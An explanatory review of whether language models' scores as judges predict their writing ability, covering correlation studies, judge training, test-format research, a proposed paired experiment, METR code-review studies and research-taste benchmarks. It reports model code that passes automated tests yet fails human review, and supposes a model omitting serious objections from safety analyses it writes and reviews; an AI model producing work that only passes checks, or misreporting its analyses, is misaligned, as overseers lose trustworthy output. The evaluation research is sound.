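A judging score can stand in for writing ability only if models that judge better also write better, and if this remains true after developers train models to judge. A model doesn't have to be equally good at both, because the score only has to rank models correctly by writing ability.

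### Whether the two abilities rise together

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models as writers and as judges. The writing ranking was based on GPT-4o's comparisons of each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The judging ranking was based on how well each model's verdicts on such pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4o's. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on a set of challenging, mostly technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set.

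These figures exclude more than half of all pairs, because GPT-4o changed its verdict on them when the order was swapped. Including them lowers the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74. Both lists also used GPT-4o as the standard, so a model with similar preferences would do well on both.

Public votes on chatbot answers are a more independent standard. Across 23 models, judging scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with a ranking based on such votes. But scores on a test of following formatting instructions, which involves no judging, had a correlation of 0.92 with the same ranking. Much of the correlation for judging is therefore probably due to stronger models being better at most things. Judging scores are useful for telling strong models from weak ones, but less useful for choosing between similar ones.

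The link between answering well and judging well is also weaker on individual questions than in overall scores. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 21 tasks, most with short answers. Models that answered more questions correctly were usually better judges, but whether a model could answer a particular question only weakly predicted whether it would correctly judge another model's answer to it. After the researchers controlled for whether that other answer was right, 25 of 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. One reason is that every model approved too many answers, so a model could know the right answer and still accept a wrong one.

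### Whether the link survives training on judging

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version of each model only for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. They then had both versions solve new problems and judge another model's solutions.

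| Model size (parameters) | Trained to | Correct verdicts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solve | 46.0% | 20.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 62.3% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | Solve | 55.2% | 28.5% |
| 3 billion | Judge | 65.7% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | Solve | 68.8% | 38.9% |
| 7 billion | Judge | 69.5% | 38.4% |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, so practice in judging can carry over to producing answers. But the training also made judging scores a misleading way to compare how well models solve problems. The smallest model trained to judge gave more correct verdicts than the 3-billion-parameter model trained to solve, yet it solved fewer problems.

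Learning to judge may help a model less with writing essays than with solving math problems. A model can check a mathematical solution by solving the problem itself, so practice in judging includes practice in solving, but it can learn to rate essays without writing any.

Other evidence is mixed. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) reports that training a model to judge solutions before training it to solve problems made its solutions more accurate and shorter. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a judge-trained model that did about as well as the standard assistant version of the same model on general tests, including some with free-form answers. But *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that judges trained on a single task became classifiers for that task and generalised poorly. Their skill is unlikely to transfer to writing if it doesn't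 transfer to other judging tasks.

How a model was trained probably affects what its judging score shows about its other abilities. The Qwen judge trained on a few hundred expert ratings of philosophical critiques learned to output a single digit, so its much better judging score is weak evidence that it would write better critiques. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a developer could raise a model's rank on their benchmark by training it as a judge without improving its answers.

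### What research on human tests adds

Education researchers have compared multiple-choice and written-answer tests for decades. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) reports a study in which 199 eighth-grade students answered mathematical and verbal questions in three formats with identical content. The format made little difference in mathematics, and the study found only weak evidence that written answers to the verbal questions measured something different.

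Such comparisons have to allow for noise, because an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between the people taking it. Researchers use it to estimate how strongly two tests would correlate without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

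Suppose a multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.9, an essay test has a reliability of 0.6, and their scores correlate at 0.70. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.70/√(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.95, so the two tests measure nearly the same ability. Essay tests are often less reliable because each student writes only a few essays and graders disagree.

Rodriguez's 2003 meta-analysis combined correlations between multiple-choice and written-answer scores from many studies, corrected for measurement error. The average was close to 1 when both formats used the same question wording. It was lower when the questions differed, particularly when the written part was an essay.

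This result may not apply to language models. Students mostly prepare by learning the subject, which helps with both formats, while a developer can train a model on thousands of verdicts without giving it any practice in writing. Models can also exploit clues in the answer options, as the experiments with changed formats showed. Rating a critique and writing one also aren't the same question in two formats, so the closest human comparison is between multiple-choice questions and essays, where scores were less strongly correlated. Even a perfect correlation would only mean that the best judges are the best writers, and they could still write badly.

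### How the same judge can score 90% and 60%

A judging score depends on how different the texts are. Suppose a judge has to pick the better of two essays that experts have marked out of 100. The judge estimates the difference in marks with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that it picks the better essay is:

P(correct) = Φ(difference in marks / 10)

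Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The last column shows how much better the chosen essay is, on average, than one picked at random.

| Difference between the essays | Judge is right | Gain over a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 marks | 60% | 0.25 marks |
| 5 marks | 69% | 1.0 mark |
| 13 marks | 90% | 5.2 marks |
| 20 marks | 98% | 9.5 marks |

The same judge, with the same ability, gets different scores depending on how many marks separate the pairs in the test. It scores 90% if every pair is 13 marks apart, and 60% if every pair is 2.5 marks apart. On a mixture with two of the easier 13-mark pairs for every 2.5-mark pair, it scores 80%.

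The relevant score depends on the use. An examiner separating strong essays from weak ones can rely on the 90% score. But two drafts by the same model may differ by only a few marks, in which case the 60% score applies and selecting the better draft gains a quarter of a mark. None of these scores indicates how well the judge would write an essay.

The accuracy of real judges also varies across sets of texts. In tests reported in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B picked the better of two continuations 85% of the time for Wikipedia passages but only 66% of the time for passages from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that judges spotted completely wrong answers more easily than partly wrong ones, so a test with many completely wrong answers makes them look better.

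### Cues, noise and unequal effort

A judge can also score well by responding to surface features. The untrained judges in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* tended to favour continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the passage. If the better texts in a test also have neater endings, such judges will look competent.

A model can pass or fail a judging test because of one word in the prompt. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes a simple test in which seven small models compared stories with copies whose words were in random order. All seven reliably preferred the real stories when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models still passed, but all five trained models failed, and one of those five preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time.

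Noise in the expert labels makes good judges look worse than they are. If a judge is right with probability a, the labels are right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If the labels on pairs of texts are right 80% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with them 80% of the time. A judge that agrees with them 60% of the time is right on two thirds of the pairs. But if the judge and the labellers share a bias, agreement overstates the judge's accuracy.

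The measured gap between judging and writing also depends on the effort put into each. Cooper and colleagues run every model at its maximum effort and token limit for the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so comparing that score with one quick draft by the same model would exaggerate the gap. Putting more work into the rating prompts than the writing prompts would also exaggerate it.

### A paired experiment that would measure the gap

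Researchers could measure the gap directly by having the same model judge and criticise the same texts at the same level of effort. They could collect 100 pairs of unpublished essays and have a panel of three experts decide which essay in each pair is better. The model would name the better essay in each pair and, in a separate session, critique each essay without giving a verdict. Another expert would do the same tasks. Editors who don't know the panel's decisions would then choose an essay from each pair after reading the model's critiques, the expert's critiques or no critiques.

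The common scale is the share of pairs in which the choice matches the panel's. The results might look like this:

| Source of help | Verdicts | Editors' choices after reading critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 70% |
| Human expert | 82% | 78% |
| None | Not applicable | 62% |

In this invented example, the model's verdicts are 10 points more useful than its critiques, while the expert's are 4 points more useful. The model trails the expert by 2 points at judging and 8 at writing critiques. The experiment would test both whether the model judges better than it writes critiques and whether it is closer to human experts at judging than at writing critiques.

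The judging and critique-writing tasks should come with the same rubric and the same number of worked examples. If the judge can average several ratings, the critic should be able to write several drafts. Other experts should grade the critiques without knowing who wrote them, because a bad argument for the right essay can persuade an editor. Graders may still recognise a model's style, so the researchers should ask them to guess who wrote each critique and check whether those guesses affect the marks.

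Researchers could compare a model's judging with its essay writing by having the model and ten experts write essays on the same questions and judge one another's work. The model's rank among the experts would put both skills on a common scale. If it ranked third as a judge and ninth as a writer, it would be closer to the best experts at judging than at writing.

Such experiments are expensive. Suppose an expert needs an hour to write a critique, 20 minutes to choose between two essays and 10 minutes to grade a critique, and two experts grade each critique. The 100-pair experiment then takes about 570 hours, or $68,000 at $120 an hour. Adding another model costs about $12,000 for the editors and graders, whereas having that model judge the same pairs requires only computing time.

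Even 100 pairs may be too few. If the model's verdict and the editor's choice differ on 30 of them, the 95% interval around a 10-point gap is about ±11 points. Halving that margin would take about 400 pairs and cost roughly $270,000.

Judging tests are worth keeping because researchers can save money by reusing the same expert labels for every new model and every version of a model during training. They could run the paired experiment on a few models to learn how well judging scores predict writing quality, use judging scores alone for the models in between, and repeat the experiment when training methods change. Judging scores are also useful when a model will select drafts or train other models.

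### Code that passes tests but fails review

In programming, a score that is easy to compute can leave out a lot. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the model's code passed the projects' automated tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers also reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found that none was ready to use.

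Four of these 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the model had done much of the work.

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four people who maintain such projects review 296 pieces of code by five AI models without knowing who had written them. To measure noise in the reviews, METR also gave the maintainers human-written code that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of it. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this correction, roughly half of the model-written code that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted.

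These studies compared different graders on the same task, so they don't measure a gap between judging and writing. They do show that work can meet a checkable standard but miss other requirements that matter to its users. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet those requirements. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompts might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

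Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that few tests remain that are short, text-only and easy to grade, and on which experts beat models. Epoch AI recommends that evaluators accept harder grading, and suggests entering models' work where people already judge one another, such as law reviews, conferences' best-paper awards and short-story contests. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had already graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Such venues supply experienced judges and human competitors, but one prize or rejection is a noisy result, so evaluators would need many entries.

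### Judgement about what to do next

Rating a finished text differs from deciding what to work on. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Where progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, according to METR's summary. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement. Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste* that METR also found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

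*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this ability, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In eight AI research tasks, the model or human being tested only described experiments, and the same coding agent always carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. The study compared the chip time models needed with the time needed in the best human attempt on each task, drawn from 24 experts. If the best expert needs 20 hours to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

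Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Separating design from coding didn't seem to distort the results, because Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it also wrote the code (0.80, compared with 0.84).

The high score seems to depend partly on clear feedback. When the researchers withheld the scoring method and the intermediate scores on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. Those experts first measured how much identical runs varied, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

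Models look much better on TasteVal than on TASTE, where they chose between research proposals little better than chance. In TasteVal, a model can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, and it is scored on the final outcome. In TASTE, it has to predict expert opinion before anyone has done the research. A model can therefore be good at directing a series of experiments but poor at choosing among untested plans.

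Kanke found a similar weakness in models' choices among their own ideas. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, and other AI systems carried them out. Model reviewers considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's top choice among its five ideas was the one the reviewers valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the idea the model had written first worked about as well. The models could produce worthwhile experiments but were not clearly able to rank them. No human experts checked the reviewers' verdicts.

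### Mistakes in both directions

Companies and governments use capability tests to decide how much to rely on a model and how strictly to control it. If they look only at judging scores, they may overestimate or underestimate what the model can do.

Suppose an AI company lets a model write safety analyses because the model rates arguments almost as well as experts do. The model may recognise a serious objection when someone else states it but leave it out of its own analysis. If the same model also reviews the analysis, it may not catch the omission. Cooper and colleagues point out that much work on AI risk lacks practical tests that would reveal such mistakes. Before delegating this work, the company would need experts to grade analyses that the model wrote under realistic conditions.

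A model that writes poor research plans may still be capable of dangerous research, because a better procedure or a little training might improve its plans. A multi-stage procedure helped the AAAI-26 reviewing system find more planted errors, and experts preferred GPT-4o's literary passages to human ones after it was fine-tuned. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.0 chose experiments more efficiently when it had more time to think. If a company bases its safeguards on a model's weak first attempt, they may be too loose for what users can later get the model to do. Underrating a model can also deprive safety researchers of useful help.

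A high judging score is weak evidence that a model will write reliable analyses. But it is a reason for caution when a company wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because developers can use a good judge to select better drafts or train a better writer. The company should try both methods before it treats poor writing as a limit on what the model can do.
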